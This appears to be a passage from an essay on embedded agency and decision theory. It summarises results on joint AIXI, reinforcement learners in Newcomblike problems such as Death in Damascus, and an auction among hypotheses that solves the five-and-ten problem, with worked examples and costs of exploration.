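Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, a learning agent that predicts its own actions. Its model gives every finite history a positive probability, so it never has to divide by zero. Yet the agent can fail to learn about actions that it does take. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for an environment with two possible actions and a constant reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability the model gives to the whole run of correct rewards tends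 to zero as the run gets longer. For ordinary AIXI's model, this probability stays above some fixed positive number.

The trouble arises partly because some of the model's programs may stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the model learn to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether this also works for random environments is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

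Wyeth and Hutter's negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions itself, so the theorem shows that a guarantee is missing, not that the agent would behave badly in practice.

Meulemans and colleagues avoid the mismatch by enlarging the set of hypotheses. They do this in two ways, with reflective oracles, introduced in the previous section, and with a new predictor whose hypotheses may include programs that use that predictor. An agent built in either way can have a grain of truth about itself. But this ensures only that it accurately forecasts what actually happens, which the agent in the five-and-ten example already did.

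### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues study reinforcement learners that have no model of themselves or of the world, only running estimates of each action's value. They place these learners in what they call Newcomblike decision processes, where rewards and later events may depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. The designer specifies the reward an action would give even under a policy that never takes it, so every value is defined, but the learner observes only the rewards for actions it takes.

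As the security guard section explained, a learner that explores forever can settle only on a policy whose actions are all best given that policy. If the learner doesn't explore forever, the actions its policy keeps using must still be equally good, but they need not be the best. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one that always takes the $5 bill.

Bell and colleagues prove that a policy meeting the stricter condition always exists if rewards and events depend continuously on the policy. But a learner may be unable to reach it. In the problem known as Death in Damascus, a person can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to one of the cities after predicting the person's policy. Avoiding Death is worth 10 and meeting him is worth 0. If the person stays in Damascus with probability p, and Death goes there with the same probability, the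 values are

stay in Damascus: 10 × (1 − p)

flee to Aleppo: 10p

Only p = 1/2 makes both choices equally good. An epsilon-exploring learner whose exploration rate shrinks to zero eventually takes its preferred action nearly all the time, so it can never settle at 1/2. If it favours Damascus, Death meets it there, its estimate of Damascus's value falls, and it moves to Aleppo, where the same thing happens.

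A softmax learner can do better because it favours the higher estimate only slightly when the estimates are close. The designer gradually strengthens this preference by lowering a parameter called the temperature. Bell and colleagues simulated this learner in a version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy in this version is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough.

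Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only stable policy is to take each a third of the time. Near that policy, the softmax learner's new estimates tend to push it away, and Bell and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the learner almost surely never settles. In simulations, an epsilon-exploring learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copied its probabilities. The learner lost 10 for each defeat and gained 1 for each win, and it cycled through the three moves in longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that even the overall share of each move never settles.

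Exploration keeps the learner from neglecting a better action indefinitely. But when rewards depend on the learner's policy, the estimates that exploration corrects can go out of date as soon as the learner acts on them.

### An auction for control

Oesterheld and colleagues don't assign rewards to untaken options. Their reason is clearest in a problem with two options. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it chooses the second. A deterministic agent that knew both values would always prefer the option it doesn't take. An agent that goes by the rewards it receives avoids this problem, because the second option gives 0 every time the agent takes it.

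The agent described earlier must not overestimate its rewards in the long run, and must test any hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the agent expects. An auction among the hypotheses can satisfy both requirements. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. The winning bid is also the agent's estimate of that day's reward. Every hypothesis gets a small daily allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity.

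The author's own example applies this to the five-and-ten problem, with rewards of at most $20.

| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promises | Initial wealth | Allowance on day n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | the $5 | $5 | $5 | $1/n |
| Ten | the $10 | $10 | $0 | $2/n |
| Twenty | the $5 | $20 | $0 | $1/n |

Five wins the first seven auctions, bidding $5 and getting $5 back each time. By day 8, Ten has collected an allowance of about $5.19 and outbids Five. The agent takes the $10, and Ten's wealth rises to about $10.25. Ten can now bid its full promise of $10 every day and get the same amount back.

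The agent never conditions on taking the $10. It takes the bill because Ten eventually has enough money to win a test, and it raises its estimate because the test succeeds. The rich trader that misled the logical inductor could keep control without losing money because the market cancelled its bets on the untaken bill. In this auction, once Ten can afford its promise, a hypothesis that recommends the $5 has to bid more than $10 to keep Ten out, so it would lose more than $5 a day until it ran out of money.

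Random exploration would also lead the agent to take the $10, but Oesterheld and colleagues object to making randomness a requirement of rationality. Learning theorists often ask for low regret, which is the difference between the reward of the best available option and the reward the agent gets. An agent that can randomise independently of its surroundings can achieve this, but the result may be bad. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p has the following values:

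one box: 1/4 + p/2

both boxes: 1/4 + 3p/4

The agent's expected regret is p²/4, which is lowest if it always takes both boxes. But it then receives only 1/4, when it would receive 3/4 by always taking one box.

### What the tests cost

In the auction above, Twenty's promise is false, but the agent still has to test it. Twenty can outbid Ten only when its wealth exceeds $10, which first happens on day 12,368. The agent then takes the $5 instead of its usual $10. Twenty pays just over $10 for a reward of $5, so it needs to save another $5 before it can win again, around day 1.8 million. The tests never stop, but their average daily cost tends to zero.

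Small allowances make such tests rare, but they also delay good hypotheses. The list of hypotheses may be infinite, so allowances must also shrink down the list. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest 1/(n × i²) on day n for the hypothesis in position i. If Ten were in position 100 and received this allowance in dollars, it would not have saved $5 until a day whose number has more than 21,000 digits. With 1/(√n × i²), it would need about 625 million days. But if Twenty's allowance were $1/√n instead of $1/n, the agent would test it about 400 times in the first million days instead of once. Whatever the allowance, the guarantees concern only the long run, and if one of the tested options is fatal, the agent may not survive to benefit from them.

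The agent also needs more computing power than its hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses include every program that runs within a certain time limit, and the agent itself runs within that limit. One hypothesis could then calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the highest possible reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never justify rejecting the hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that extra computing time is enough to avoid this, even if the extra factor grows as slowly as one likes.

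The requirements don't say when the agent must run its tests, which matters if other players can coordinate their actions with those tests. Oesterheld and colleagues show that two such agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises more than the agent's estimate is tested only in rounds when the other player also defects, so the agent earns 1 and the hypothesis fails. But the same construction can keep both players at an average payoff of 1.1, little better than constant defection. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 1.5 is then also tested only when the other player defects, so the agent earns nothing by following it.
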